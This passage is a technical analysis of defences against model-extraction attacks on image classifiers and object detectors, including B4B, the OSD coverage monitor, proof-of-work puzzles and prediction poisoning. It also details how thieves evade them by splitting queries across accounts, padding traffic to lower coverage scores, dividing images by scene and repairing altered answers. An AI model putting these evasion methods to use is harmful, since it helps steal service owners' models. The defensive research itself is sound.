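Using a second account helped the thief a little. Two accounts with 50,000 queries each produced a copy that scored 39.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 12.0% for one account that sent all 100,000. But one account that stopped at 50,000 already reached 35.7%, so the second account added only about four points. Using more than two accounts did worse, since the thief spent 10,000 queries from each account on translation. Dubiński and colleagues conclude that ten accounts would leave no queries for training. This assumes a total of 100,000 queries, and a thief with more money could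 send more.

The second encoder, trained with DINO, gave similar results. The customer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 went from 94.5% to 94.3%, and the accuracy of a copy made with 100,000 queries fell from 75.1% to 19.3%. A copy made using two accounts with 50,000 queries each reached 45.6%.

*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* also tests stricter settings for the SimSiam encoder in its appendix. When the full penalty applied at 50% coverage, customers lost almost no accuracy. At 30%, customers' accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.4% to 88.1% because their own coverage was close to the limit. Lowering α to 0.1 brought it back to 90.2%. Oddly, the thief with 50,000 queries did better under the 30% limit (30.8%) than under the 50% limit (15.5%), although the stricter limit adds more noise. The results probably vary between runs by more than the small error margins in the tables, so an owner shouldn't read much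 into differences of a few points.

Each of these thieves sent at least 50,000 images in total. B4B gives nearly clean answers to early queries, but its experiments don't show how good a copy a thief could make with only 10,000. This matters for detectors because 10,000 images were enough to make the MEAOD copies.

### Honest customers with wide coverage

In the B4B tests, each customer sent one narrow collection of images. The widest collection Dubiński and colleagues measured, photographs of 118 dog breeds, filled more buckets than CIFAR-10 and fewer than full ImageNet. They infer that a customer sending it would still get clean vectors. They didn't test a customer with an honest reason to send varied photographs, though such customers are easy to imagine.

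A photo library that wants to make its archive searchable sends pictures of many different subjects. If its 100,000 photographs are as varied as ImageNet, it fills about 80% of the buckets and receives vectors with a noise level of 1, which makes them useless. Coverage alone cannot distinguish the library from the thieves in the table, and the library may be one of the owner's largest customers.

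An aggregator passes on queries from many clients through one account. Suppose it has 20 clients who each fill 10% of the buckets, independently of one another. Together they fill 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, so all of them get bad answers even though each has a narrow job. The owner also can't single out a thief who joins as the 21st client, because it can't tell which client sent which image. The owner therefore needs an identifier for each end client, which the contract can require.

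A benchmark team compares several services by sending each the same broad test set. Noise would make the owner's model look worse than its competitors in a published comparison. This is the simplest case to settle in advance because the team sends few queries and can easily identify itself.

Coverage as B4B counts it never falls, so a customer whose individual jobs are narrow can still build up broad coverage over time. For example, an agency that analyses shop shelves in spring, traffic in summer and crops in autumn gradually fills more buckets. Clearing the record every month would solve the agency's problem, but it would also help an attacker who spreads 10,000 images over a year.

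Xu and colleagues admit that honest users with very diverse queries may get stronger penalties, but treat such users as rare exceptions. They found that accuracy stayed high for users who covered up to five communities. Before turning on the defense, a service's owner can check whether users with broad coverage are rare by calculating the coverage of existing accounts from stored queries. If three accounts out of 2,000 exceed the planned limit, the owner can talk to those customers, but if 200 do, coverage isn't a usable signal for that service.

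### Thieves who need little coverage

Xu and colleagues tested a thief who knows which communities the owner counts and takes most queries from one of them. On a network of research papers with three classes, the copy reached 55% accuracy, compared with 32% for an ordinary thief under the same defence and 87% without any defence. Concentrating the queries avoided part of the penalty, but the copy was poor because the queries covered little of the network.

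That result holds for a thief who wants the whole model, because the test measured the copy's accuracy across the whole network. A thief who wants only one community would get the same answers as customers who stayed within one community, and the answers there were nearly as accurate as the undefended model's.

The same applies to a detector. Suppose it recognises 80 classes and a thief wants to copy only its detection of pedestrians, cars and lorries in daylight. If these images fill 30% of the buckets, B4B's main settings would add a noise level of 0.0002, which has no practical effect. The copy would be useless for the other 77 classes, but the thief doesn't need them.

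Lowering the limit for everyone doesn't solve this, since it would affect customers with similar jobs first. Measuring coverage within a class may help more. A customer with one car park camera sends images of cars from one angle, against one background, while a thief who wants a good copy of the "car" class needs images of many kinds of cars, from many angles and in different weather. Their coverage of the whole feature space may be similar, but the thief's coverage of the region for cars should be much wider. Neither B4B nor ADAGE measures this, and neither was built for images that contain several objects. A coverage monitor for a detector therefore has to define its regions around the detector's own classes and objects.

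## Building a coverage monitor for an object detector

Li and colleagues measure coverage for each object instead of each image. They present their monitor, OSD (Object detector Steal Detection), as the first defence against extraction designed for object detectors. Its first stage flags accounts whose objects spread too quickly through the detector's feature space. Its second stage returns slightly wrong boxes to the flagged accounts and checks whether their later queries change. The owner needs access to every query and to the detector's internals, which Li and colleagues assume in their conference slides. The owner also has to choose most of the settings, because the paper gives no values for its thresholds.

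### Training an encoder on the detector's own features

A detector's backbone is the large part of the network that turns an image into internal features, which smaller parts then turn into boxes and classes. Li and colleagues advise against measuring coverage directly on these features because some regions of the feature space are much denser than others. Coverage would be the number of chosen reference points that an account's objects come close to, so it would depend on how tightly the features are packed. In a street-scene detector, thousands of ordinary cars might all lie near one reference point, while three unusual vehicles each lie near a different one. The three vehicles would then score higher than the thousands of cars.

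OSD therefore adds a small fully connected network on top of the backbone. The owner keeps the backbone's parameters fixed and trains only the added layers, using a contrastive loss, which needs no labels. For each training picture, the owner makes two altered versions, such as two different crops. The loss rewards the network for giving these two similar vectors and for giving other pictures different ones. Every vector has length 1, so all of them lie on the surface of a sphere, and the dot product of two vectors measures how similar they are. For two versions x and y of one picture and a set of other pictures x_i, the loss is

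L = −log( e^(f(x)·f(y)/τ) / ( e^(f(x)·f(y)/τ) + Σ_i e^(f(x_i)·f(y)/τ) ) )

where f is the encoder and τ is a fixed number called the temperature. Suppose τ is 0.5, the two versions have a similarity of 0.9, and two other pictures have similarities of 0.8 and 0.1 to y. The loss is 0.70. If training pushes the closer of the two other pictures away, to a similarity of 0.1, the loss falls to 0.34.

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, proved why this evens out the space. As the number of other pictures grows, the loss separates into two terms. One is smallest when both versions of a picture have the same vector, and the other is smallest when the vectors spread evenly over the sphere. When they mapped CIFAR-10 images onto a circle, a contrastive encoder spread them more evenly than an encoder trained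 on class labels or an untrained one.

Coverage depends on the mix of training objects, because the encoder spreads those objects evenly over the sphere. If 60% of them are cars, cars will take up about 60% of the sphere. Real data may not spread this evenly, since pictures may vary in too few ways to fill the sphere. OSD is also limited because its added layers can only separate objects that the frozen backbone already represents differently. An owner can check the spread by counting how many training objects lie closest to each reference point. If a few points are closest to most of the objects, the encoder needs more training or a larger added network.

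### Choosing the anchor points

OSD's reference points, called anchor points, are vectors of items in the training set. The owner goes through the training data one item at a time and adds an item's vector to the list if its similarity to every existing anchor is below a threshold, θ_a. Li and colleagues ended up with about 20,000 anchors. The monitor compares anchors with objects cut out of queries, so the anchors should also come from cut-out objects.

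Suppose the vectors lie on a circle and θ_a is 0.9, which means that anchors must be at least 26 degrees apart. Five training objects arrive at 0, 10, 30, 50 and 90 degrees. The first becomes an anchor, and the object at 10 degrees is too close to it. The object at 30 degrees becomes an anchor, the one at 50 is too close to it, and the one at 90 becomes an anchor. In the opposite order, the anchors would be at 90, 50 and 10 degrees. The choice of anchors depends on the order, but any two anchors are always at least 26 degrees apart.

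The threshold sets the number of anchors, which involves the same trade-off as the number of buckets in B4B. The owner can try several thresholds and keep the one that best separates stored customer traffic from a simulated theft.

Anchor selection happens only once. With 500,000 training objects and 20,000 anchors, it takes at most 10 billion comparisons, which a graphics card handles easily. If each vector has 128 numbers, the list of anchors takes up about 10 megabytes, and all accounts share it.

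The owner should also record the class of the object behind each anchor. OSD doesn't use the class, but recording it adds almost no overhead and lets the monitor report coverage for each class. Per-class coverage may expose an attacker who is trying to steal only the detector's ability to detect cars.

Retraining the detector changes the backbone and every vector it produces, so the old anchors and the accounts' records no longer match new queries. An owner who updates the detector often may prefer to keep one old backbone running just for the monitor, since restarting the records would also erase the coverage a thief has already accumulated.

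### Marking the anchors an account has reached

For each query, the monitor cuts out the objects, computes their vectors and collects them in a buffer. When the buffer is full, it compares the vectors with all the anchors and updates the account's list of marks, one per anchor. Anchor A_i counts as reached if any vector q in the buffer is similar enough to it:

C_i = 1 if max_q sim(A_i, q) > θ_c, and 0 otherwise

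Coverage = Σ_i C_i / (number of anchors)

The published formula for C_i swaps the two values, giving 0 for a reached anchor and 1 for the rest. Under that formula, an account that had sent no queries would have 100% coverage, which would fall as its queries reached more anchors. The rest of the method requires C_i to be 1 for a reached anchor. C_i must also stay at 1 when later buffers miss that anchor, or the coverage would describe only the latest buffer.

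The paper leaves open how to compute the vectors of the cut-out objects. Running the backbone again on each one would be slow for a street scene with 19 objects. The owner can instead reuse features that the detector has already computed for the whole image. Many detectors have a feature pyramid, a set of feature maps at several resolutions, which Lin, Dollár and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection*. Their two-stage detector takes a 7 × 7 grid of features from inside each box, using the map at level

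k = ⌊4 + log₂(√(w × h) / 224)⌋

where w and h are the box's width and height in pixels and the brackets mean rounding down. A car measuring 200 × 100 pixels goes to level 3, and one measuring 450 × 450 goes to level 5, which is coarser. An owner who takes this shortcut has to train the added layers on features extracted in the same way.

The marks for 20,000 anchors take up 2.5 kilobytes per account. The monitor doesn't need to store customers' images, which makes it easier to ask for permission to run it.

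### Why coverage per query misleads

OSD doesn't compare accounts by coverage itself. It divides coverage by n, the number of queries the account has sent:

v = Coverage / n

The monitor flags the account if v exceeds a threshold θ_v. Li and colleagues call v the growth rate of coverage and reason that a thief's coverage grows faster than a customer's. But v is an average since the account's first query, and it falls as queries accumulate for both thieves and customers.

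Suppose a new customer has sent 20 images and reached 1% of the anchors, while a thief has sent 1,000 images and reached 40%. The customer scores 0.05 percentage points per image and the thief 0.04, so any threshold that flags the thief also flags the customer.

This happens because almost every object reaches a new anchor at first, but later more and more objects land near anchors the account has already reached. As a simple model, suppose each image contains ten objects, each object reaches one anchor, and an account's objects fall evenly over K of the 20,000 anchors. After n images, the account has reached about K × (1 − e^(−10n/K)) anchors. In the table, K is 1,000 for the customer and 16,000 for the thief, and scores are in percentage points per image.

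| Images sent | Customer's coverage | Customer's score | Thief's coverage | Thief's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9% | 0.045 | 1.0% | 0.050 |
| 100 | 3.2% | 0.032 | 4.8% | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 0.005 | 37.2% | 0.037 |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | 0.0005 | 79.8% | 0.008 |

A threshold of 0.04 flags both accounts after 20 images and neither after 1,000. A threshold of 0.03 still catches the thief at 1,000 images, but it also flags the customer for at least the first 100. This flaw does little harm in an experiment where every account has sent the same number of images, but a live service constantly gains new customers, and each starts with a high score.

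A thief can also use the average to avoid detection. An account that sends 50,000 frames from a car park and then 1,000 varied street photographs might reach 42% of the anchors. Its score would be 0.0008, far below that of most honest new accounts.

### Comparing accounts at equal counts

The monitor should compare each account's coverage with that of honest accounts that have sent the same number of objects. It should count objects rather than images because a customer with busy scenes gains coverage faster per image. Counting objects also prevents a thief from lowering the score by adding images that contain no objects.

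The owner might set checkpoints at 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 objects, compute the coverage that existing accounts had reached at each one, and set the threshold near the top of that range. With 2,000 existing accounts, a threshold at the 99th percentile would flag about 20 of them at each checkpoint, few enough for someone to review individually. The monitor should also restart the count at regular intervals, so that old traffic doesn't hide new behaviour, and keep a separate lifetime record. Each extra set of marks takes up another 2.5 kilobytes.

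Later checkpoints separate the accounts better but let the thief extract more of the model. In the table, the thief's coverage is 1.1 times the customer's after 20 images, 1.5 times after 100 and 7 times after 1,000. Early detection seems possible, since the thieves' copies in Li and colleagues' tests had reached only 7% to 14% of the victim's mAP50 when OSD caught them.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a monitor for language models that also compares equal amounts of traffic. It turns each text query into a vector and compares each batch of 1,500 with equally large batches of past honest queries. It measures the difference with maximum mean discrepancy, which is high when queries resemble others in their own batch more than they resemble those in the other batch. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores from 1,000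 comparisons between honest batches, so setting it requires no examples of attacks. The monitor caught every batch that came entirely from an attacker and flagged 0.3% of honest batches.

A 95th-percentile threshold would normally flag about 5% of honest batches. The observed rate was probably lower because the monitor averages each new batch's score over 20 comparisons, while the threshold comes from single comparisons, which vary more. An owner who copies this procedure should calculate the scores for new batches and the scores used to set the threshold the same way, or the threshold will be stricter or looser than intended.

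The discrepancy score suits a detector less well. The honest batches in that test were sampled at random from the same pool as the reference batches. Traffic from a single car park camera looks very different from the pooled traffic of all customers, so a discrepancy monitor would probably flag it. A coverage monitor would give this narrow traffic a low score.

### Shortening the vectors, and what the monitor costs

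As queries arrive, the monitor has to compare every object from every account with 20,000 anchors. Li and colleagues reduce this work by shortening the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most and keeps only each vector's position along the first few. The monitor then uses ordinary distance instead of the dot product, so an anchor counts as reached when the smallest distance to it falls *below* a threshold.

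Ordinary PCA must be recomputed from all the vectors whenever new ones arrive. OSD instead updates the previous result using only the new vectors. Its method is adapted from one developed for live charts in *An Incremental Dimensionality Reduction Method for Visualizing Streaming Multidimensional Data* (Fujiwara, Chou and colleagues, 2019). For n old and m new vectors of d numbers each, the work is proportional to d × m² instead of d² × (n + m) + d³. With d = 128, n = 10,000 and m = 100, that is about 1.3 million steps instead of 168 million. A forgetting factor f, between 0 and 1, gradually reduces the influence of old vectors, so that only about the last m/(1 − f) count. With m = 100 and f = 0.99, that is 10,000 vectors.

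Each update can rotate or flip the whole arrangement, which would make stored positions useless for comparison. A Procrustes transformation corrects this by finding the shift, scaling and rotation that best fit the new positions onto the old ones:

minimise ‖c(P′ + vτᵀ)R − P‖²

Here P and P′ hold the old and new positions of the same points, c is the scale, R is the rotation, τ is the shift, and v is a column of ones that applies the shift to every point. Fujiwara and colleagues used this step to help viewers follow points on a chart, and OSD uses it so that the monitor can compare results from different rounds. OSD also keeps only the vectors from recent rounds, along with their shortened positions.

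OSD runs separately for each account, so if the PCA is fitted to each account's own traffic, the monitor measures different accounts in different spaces. Shortening the vectors with PCA can also make distant points look close. For example, (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 5) are 5 apart, but they coincide if the PCA drops the third number. A camera whose pictures never vary in that direction could then get credit for anchors it never came near. Fitting the PCA once, on the anchors, and using it for every account avoids the problem and makes the Procrustes step unnecessary.

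Even then, PCA can discard most of the variation in the encoder's vectors. If the vectors spread evenly over the sphere, every direction carries the same amount of variation, and keeping ten of 128 directions retains only 8% of it. Real vectors will be less evenly spread, so ten directions will retain more. In Li and colleagues' tests, the shortened vectors gave better accuracy than full ones in six of twelve settings, equal accuracy in four and worse in two. With full vectors, comparing 19 objects with 20,000 anchors takes about 49 million multiplications, while a modern detector typically needs billions for one image. Full vectors are therefore a sensible starting point, and an owner can add PCA if the comparison is too slow.

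Li and colleagues timed 1,000 queries with and without OSD on two graphics cards. OSD increased the time by between 9.7% (Fast R-CNN on driving images, from 351 to 385 seconds) and 22.6% (YOLOv5 on everyday images, from 115 to 141 seconds), and memory use by no more than 5%. The monitor added between 17 and 34 milliseconds per image, so the percentage will be much higher for a service that normally answers in 20 milliseconds. The first stage doesn't change the answer, so the server can return the boxes immediately and update the coverage afterwards.

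### Shifting the large boxes

The first stage flags some honest accounts, and Li and colleagues added the second stage to clear them. For a flagged account, the monitor moves every box larger than a size threshold θ_l by a random amount:

x′ = x + r_x × w

y′ = y + r_y × h

Here w and h are the box's width and height, and r_x and r_y are random numbers between −α and α. Li and colleagues expect a copy trained on the shifted boxes to get worse at detecting large objects. Because the thief uses the copy to choose the next images, they also expect later queries to contain fewer large objects.

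The monitor shifts boxes in the next N_p = η × N_f images, where N_f is the number the account sent before the flag and η is a setting. Training the copy takes time, so only the last 20% of these images count. The monitor then calculates

P = (O′_l / O′) / (O_l / O)

where O is the number of objects the account sent before the flag, O_l is the number of large ones among them, and O′ and O′_l are the same counts for the last 20% of the shifted images. If P is below a threshold θ_p, OSD blocks the account. Otherwise it treats the account as honest.

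Suppose an account sent 1,000 images before it was flagged, containing 6,000 objects, of which 1,500 were large. With η = 0.5, the monitor shifts boxes in the next 500 images and counts objects in the last 100 of them. If these 100 images contain 600 objects, 90 of them large, the share of large objects has dropped from 25% to 15%, so P is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.8, the monitor blocks the account. If 138 of the 600 objects were large, P would be 0.92 and the monitor would not block the account. If an account sends no large objects, which is likely with aerial photographs, P is undefined and the test can't run.

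The shift has to be proportional to the size of the box. *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations* (2022) found that moving perfect boxes by one pixel in a random direction reduced mAP by 41.7% for small objects but only 1.7% for large ones, so moving a large box by a few pixels would have almost no effect.

Training on badly placed boxes hurts a detector much only if the errors are large. In *Robust Object Detection With Inaccurate Bounding Boxes*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) randomly moved and resized every box in the VOC training set. A Faster R-CNN's mAP50 fell from 77.2 to 76.3 with errors of up to 10% of the box's size, and to 71.2, 60.1 and 42.5 with errors of up to 20%, 30% and 40%. A thief can repair part of the damage, since the training method proposed in the paper raised the score at 40% from 42.5 to 63.8.

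OSD disturbs far fewer boxes than that. In the example above, a thief trains on 1,000 clean images and at most 500 with shifted large boxes, so about 8% of all boxes are wrong. Liu and colleagues also trained a Faster R-CNN on wheat photographs in which about 20% of the boxes were inaccurate. It scored 0.509 on the test images, against 0.511 when trained on the corrected boxes. A thief's copy might therefore barely change during the confirmation stage unless the shifts are very large.

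Large shifts are a problem for honest customers. Take the 200 × 100 pixel car from the first section, with corners at (100, 300) and (300, 400). If r_x is 0.1 and r_y is −0.15, the returned box has corners at (120, 285) and (320, 385), and its overlap with the true box is 0.62. If r_x and r_y were both 0.4, the overlap would be 0.22 and the box would be useless. In a street scene, the largest boxes usually belong to the nearest vehicles and people. An owner whose customers use the boxes for anything safety-related shouldn't run this stage.

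### Does a thief have to react?

Many thieves never use the copy to choose images. Someone might collect 10,000 street photographs, send them in random order and train the copy afterwards. The shifted boxes can't change which images come next, so P stays near 1 and OSD clears the account. This is also an effective way to steal, since random photographs gave most of MEAOD's result. Li and colleagues tested OSD only against attacks that use the copy to choose images, so their results don't show how often the second stage would clear a thief who chose the images in advance.

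Even a thief who does use the copy may react in the opposite way. MEAOD (Li et al.) scores each image by summing U_c × U_p over its objects, where U_c measures uncertainty about the class and U_p measures how much the copy's boxes for one object differ. A copy trained on shifted boxes will probably place large objects less consistently, which would raise U_p and move images with large objects up the list.

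Suppose the copy detects a bus with a confidence of 0.8 and a gap of 0.4 between its two most likely classes. U_c is then 0.8 × 0.6², or 0.29. Before the shift, two other boxes overlap the best one by 0.9 and 0.8, so U_p is 0.3 and the score is 0.09. After the shift, the overlaps are 0.7 and 0.6, so U_p is 0.7 and the score is 0.20. The higher score gives the thief more reason to send pictures of buses.

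The drop that OSD checks for would occur if the copy stopped detecting large objects. At a confidence of 0.2, the same bus would score 0.05, and a missed bus would add nothing. It isn't clear which effect is stronger. Liu and colleagues found that inaccurate boxes harm a detector's placement of objects much more than its classification, which suggests that the copy will still detect the bus. But YOLOv5 learns its confidence from how well its boxes fit, so badly placed boxes may lower that confidence.

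Li and colleagues chose large objects because detectors process them on the coarsest feature map, so the damage should stay there. Whether it does depends on the design of the copy. Lin and colleagues use the same prediction layers at every level of their pyramid, and in a copy built that way the damage could spread to smaller objects. If the copy got worse at all sizes, the share of large objects might not change.

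The share can also change for reasons unrelated to the shift. MEAOD's last queries are pictures from web searches, and many of these may show a single large object. If the monitor flags the thief shortly before those queries begin, P could rise above 1 and clear the thief. If an honest customer moves a camera further from the road, the images contain fewer large objects and P falls.

An owner can measure the effect by running a simulated theft twice, once with shifted boxes and once without, and comparing P. If the two values are about the same, the second stage adds no information about that kind of thief. Even if they differ, a low P is only additional evidence against an account. A high P does not clear the account, because a thief with a fixed list would also produce one.

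## Blocking, slowing or misleading a flagged account

Some flagged accounts will belong to photo archives, resellers and other customers with honest reasons for sending varied images. The owner can block a flagged account, make its queries slower or more expensive, or give it worse answers. Each response harms innocent customers in a different way, and a thief can get around each one.

### Blocking

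Blocking an innocent customer cuts off the whole service. A shop can probably manage for a day without its visitor counter, but a factory line that depends on the detector may have to stop. The owner can reduce this harm by first asking the customer what the images are for, and limiting the account to its usual daily volume until the customer answers. An innocent customer such as an archive can answer easily. A thief can lie, but the answer has to fit the classes and scenes in the account's record.

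A blocked thief keeps the answers already collected and can open another account, whose measured coverage starts at zero. If the monitor needs 1,000 images to recognise a thief, ten successive accounts can collect the 10,000 answers that MEAOD used. Blocking therefore adds only the price of new accounts to the thief's expenses, and that price is close to zero if anyone can sign up with an email address. Identity checks, deposits and low limits for new accounts raise it, but they also burden honest new users.

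A thief can also infer from a block roughly where the threshold lies. Someone blocked after 1,000 varied images can stop at 800 next time. The owner can make the threshold harder to infer by blocking flagged accounts once a week instead of immediately, but the thief collects more answers in the meantime.

### Higher prices and computing puzzles

A flat price per image high enough to stop a thief would drive away most customers. The owner could instead charge for each anchor an account newly reaches. In the simple model from the previous section, a customer with a narrow job reaches 1,000 anchors with 10,000 images, while a thief reaches almost 16,000. At 33 cents per anchor, the thief would pay about $5,300, roughly what people would charge to label 10,000 street scenes.

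Splitting the images between accounts wouldn't lower this bill, as long as every account pays for each anchor it reaches, starting with the first. If each account got some anchors free, the thief would spread the theft over many accounts. The narrow customer would pay $330, far more than the queries cost, and an honest archive would pay as much as the thief. This pricing might suit a specialised detector with a few large customers, but not a cheap mass-market service.

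In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) require computing time from customers instead of money. Before the server releases an answer, the customer's computer receives a string and must find a suffix such that the hash of the string and suffix together begins with k zero bits. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each extra bit doubles the work. The server can check the solution with a single hash.

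The server sets the difficulty of the puzzles by estimating how much the account has learned. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the owner trains 50 smaller classifiers on parts of the training data and lets them vote on each image. An answer has a low "privacy cost" if nearly all of them agree on it, because it then reveals little about the training data, and a high one if they split 26 to 24. The server adds up these costs and finds the gap x between the total and what an honest customer would have reached after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzles grows as 1.0075ˣ, so it doubles each time x increases by 93.

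The table shows results for the CIFAR-10 classifier, which had an accuracy of 95.6%.

| Who sends the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a model trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 9,000 | 148 s | 182 s | 65.7% |
| Knockoff Nets thief with CIFAR-100 images | 9,000 | 148 s | 23,921 s | 64.0% |
| Knockoff Nets thief with CIFAR-100 images | 30,000 | 494 s | 86,185 s | 87.8% |
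| Data-free thief | 20 million | 322,000 s | 2,950,000 s | 87.2% |
| Thief with images of the right kind | 8,000 | 132 s | 163 s | 91.7% |

The thief with 9,000 CIFAR-100 images needs 161 times as long as before, but still only 6.6 hours. Renting an ordinary processor for that time probably costs less than a dollar, and a thief can solve many puzzles at once on different machines. A customer mistaken for this thief would wait 2.7 seconds per image, so a camera sending one frame a second would fall behind.

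The thief in the last row, who has unlabelled images of the kind the classifier was trained on, waits no longer than an honest user and gets the best copy in the table. Someone who copies a driving detector with street photographs is in much the same position, so puzzles based on privacy cost would probably not slow the theft. An owner could instead base the puzzles' difficulty on coverage, which would also avoid training 50 extra detectors.

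The formula can also slow down honest customers. Dziedzic and colleagues use the absolute size of the gap, so an account with unusually easy images gets harder puzzles too. In their test on handwritten digits, one thief's queries had a lower total cost than the honest user's, yet the thief waited slightly longer (91 seconds against 84). A car park camera sends thousands of easy frames, so its account could build up a large gap below the honest total. The server should make puzzles harder only when an account's total cost is above the honest total.

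Splitting the queries among several accounts also defeats the formula. A gap of 1,000 gives a puzzle time of about 1,760, while ten accounts with a gap of 100 each get about 2.1 apiece, or 21 in all. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the puzzle time for each query separately, so that splitting gives no advantage, but they did not test this. In their CIFAR-10 results, queries averaged 3.3 units for the thief with CIFAR-100 images and 2.8 for the honest user, a small difference on which to base a puzzle time.

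### Poisoning a classifier's probabilities

The owner of a classifier can return probabilities that look plausible but damage a copy trained on them. A thief usually trains the copy to minimise

L = −Σ_k y_k ln q_k

where y_k is the probability that the victim returned for class k and q_k is the copy's own. Each training step then moves the copy's weights in the direction Σ_k y_k g_k, where g_k is the gradient of ln q_k, the direction that raises ln q_k fastest. By choosing the y_k, the owner influences where the step goes.

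Prediction poisoning, which Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz proposed in 2020, alters the returned probabilities, within a set distance of the true ones, to turn the training step of the thief's copy as far as possible from its proper direction. The owner can't see that copy, so they compute the gradients g_k on a stand-in model. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that doing this for each query takes a lot of computation.

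Gradient redirection (2022) simplifies the calculation. The owner picks one direction z in which to push every copy and gives each class the score s_k = z · g_k. The best altered probabilities maximise Σ_k y_k s_k. This sum is linear in the y_k, so the owner only has to move probability from the lowest-scoring classes to the highest-scoring one.

In an example from an earlier section, a classifier gave a picture probabilities of 0.60 for car, 0.35 for van, 0.04 for bus and 0.01 for bicycle. Suppose the class scores s_k are 1, −2, 3 and 0, in the same order, and the owner may move 0.2 of the probability. Moving it from van to bus gives 0.60, 0.15, 0.24 and 0.01. This raises the sum of each probability times its class score from 0.02 to 1.02, and the top class is still car.

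A customer who reads only the top class won't notice the change, but one who uses the probabilities to flag doubtful cases for human review will see "bus" where the model suspected a van. A thief can avoid the poisoned probabilities by keeping only the top class, which still gave fairly accurate copies in the Knockoff Nets tests.

Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence also changes the top class. When an image looks unfamiliar, the server returns the answer of a second model trained to be wrong. Honest customers who send unusual images get wrong answers, and thieves who send familiar-looking images get correct ones.

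### What an owner can alter in a detector's answer

A detector usually returns only one class and one confidence score per box, so the owner can't poison the probabilities of other classes. The owner can still change the confidence score, leave out boxes or move them.

Changing the confidence scores does the least damage to both the thief and honest customers. A thief can ignore the scores and train on every returned box as if a person had drawn it. If the owner lowers a score enough to put it below the thief's cut-off, it may also fall below an honest customer's.

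Leaving out boxes adds to the objects the detector misses anyway. MEAOD already repairs such gaps, and an attacker can use a free detector to fill them in for common classes. An honest customer usually has no way to check for missing boxes. If the owner drops one box in five, a station operator who counts 80 people on a platform won't know that there are 100.

Moving boxes, as OSD does with the large ones, has little effect on a copy unless the errors are big. Big errors are dangerous when the customer's software acts on the boxes. Many systems estimate how far away a car is from the bottom edge of its box:

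distance = f × h / d

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, h is its height above the road and d is how far the bottom edge lies below the horizon. With f = 1,000 and h = 1.5 metres, a car 10 metres ahead has its bottom edge 150 pixels below the horizon. If the car is 1.5 metres tall, its box is also 150 pixels tall. Moving the box up by 10% of its height makes the car appear 11.1 metres away, and moving it up by 30% makes it appear 14.3 metres away.

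If customers use the boxes to control vehicles, robots or doors, the owner should openly refuse a flagged account's queries and never alter its answers. The customers' software can be written to handle a refusal, for instance by stopping the machine or calling a person, but not a wrong box that looks normal.

### When noise protects a model

If a service can tolerate errors, its owner still has to choose what kind to add. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) compared the options in a theoretical framework called Model Privacy. They measure the harm to users as the average squared difference between the true and altered answers, U, and the protection as the error remaining in the thief's copy after n queries. They compare only defences with the same U.

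Independent random noise protects poorly because it averages out. Suppose the owner moves the left edge of every box by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. A thief who averages over 100 similar cars reduces the error to about 1 pixel. If the owner instead moves every left edge 10 pixels to the right, the average is still 10 pixels off after a million cars. U is 100 square pixels in both cases. For a thief who predicts by averaging the most similar known examples, Wang and colleagues prove that no defence beats a constant shift by more than a constant factor. Noise that stays correlated over long runs of queries protects better than independent noise but less well than a constant shift.

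Noise gives even less protection to a simple two-class model that returns only labels. If the owner flips a fixed share of the labels, below half, the copy's error still shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as it does without a defence. The owner would gain almost no protection, and customers would get some wrong labels.

An owner who knows how the thief learns can do better than a constant shift. Against a thief who fits a polynomial, Wang and colleagues use the queries to compute errors that lead the thief to a curve of too high an order. This makes the copy's error larger than U. But owners rarely know the thief's method.

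They also tested the ideas on a language model that detects hate speech. Without a defence, 1,000 queries gave a copy with 85% accuracy, although the owner had trained the original on more than 100,000 labelled sentences. Randomly shuffling some of the probabilities hardly hindered the thief, and the method of Kariyappa and Qureshi had a limited effect. Shifting every answer towards the most common class among the queries worked much better, causing the copy to assign nearly all sentences to that class.

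These results assume that thieves and honest users send the same kind of queries, so every customer suffers the full harm U. With a monitor, only flagged accounts receive altered answers. If it flags 1% of honest customers, the average harm to honest customers falls to a hundredth of U, although each flagged customer still suffers the full U.

The theorems also assume that the thief learns only from the returned answers. A thief who draws boxes by hand on 50 images can compare them with the detector's, find the 10-pixel shift and subtract it. Shifts that vary with the class and the scene would take more hand-drawn boxes to work out. Wang and colleagues did not test an object detector, so an owner would have to measure how well a copy learns these varying shifts.

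### Cleaning the altered answers

A thief can also train a model to undo the alterations, as *BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) does for encoders. The thief trains several encoders and applies the known defences to their vectors to get pairs of clean and altered vectors. The thief then uses these pairs to train one set of networks to recognise which defence an owner uses and another to restore the clean vectors.

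The largest gain was on handwritten digits, with vectors that the owner had both rounded and made noisy. There the copy's accuracy rose by 24.63 percentage points, from 71.24% to 95.87%. On harder images the gain was at most 16.26 points. The method also helped, usually by less, against defences that the thief had not practised on.

Shifted boxes should be easier to repair than vectors, because the picture shows where the object is. A thief could take a public collection of images with human-drawn boxes, shift the boxes at random and train a network to move them back. However, BESA does not disguise the thief's queries, so a coverage monitor would receive the same traffic with or without it. Ren and colleagues suggest limiting how often each user can send queries, blocking unusual query patterns and checking identities more strictly.

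### Thieves with many accounts

All these responses apply to single accounts, and OSD assumes that each thief has only one. The number of accounts a thief needs to avoid detection depends on how they divide the images. In the model from the previous section, ten accounts that each send 1,000 randomly chosen images each reach 37% of the anchors, against 5% for the customer, so all ten stand out. With 100 accounts of 100 images each, each of the thief's accounts reaches 4.8% and the customer reaches 3.2%, which are hard to tell apart.

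A thief who divides the images by scene needs far fewer accounts. Sixteen accounts could each send 625 images covering a different sixteenth of the thief's 16,000 anchors. Each account would reach 5% of all the anchors, the same share as the customer with a narrow job.

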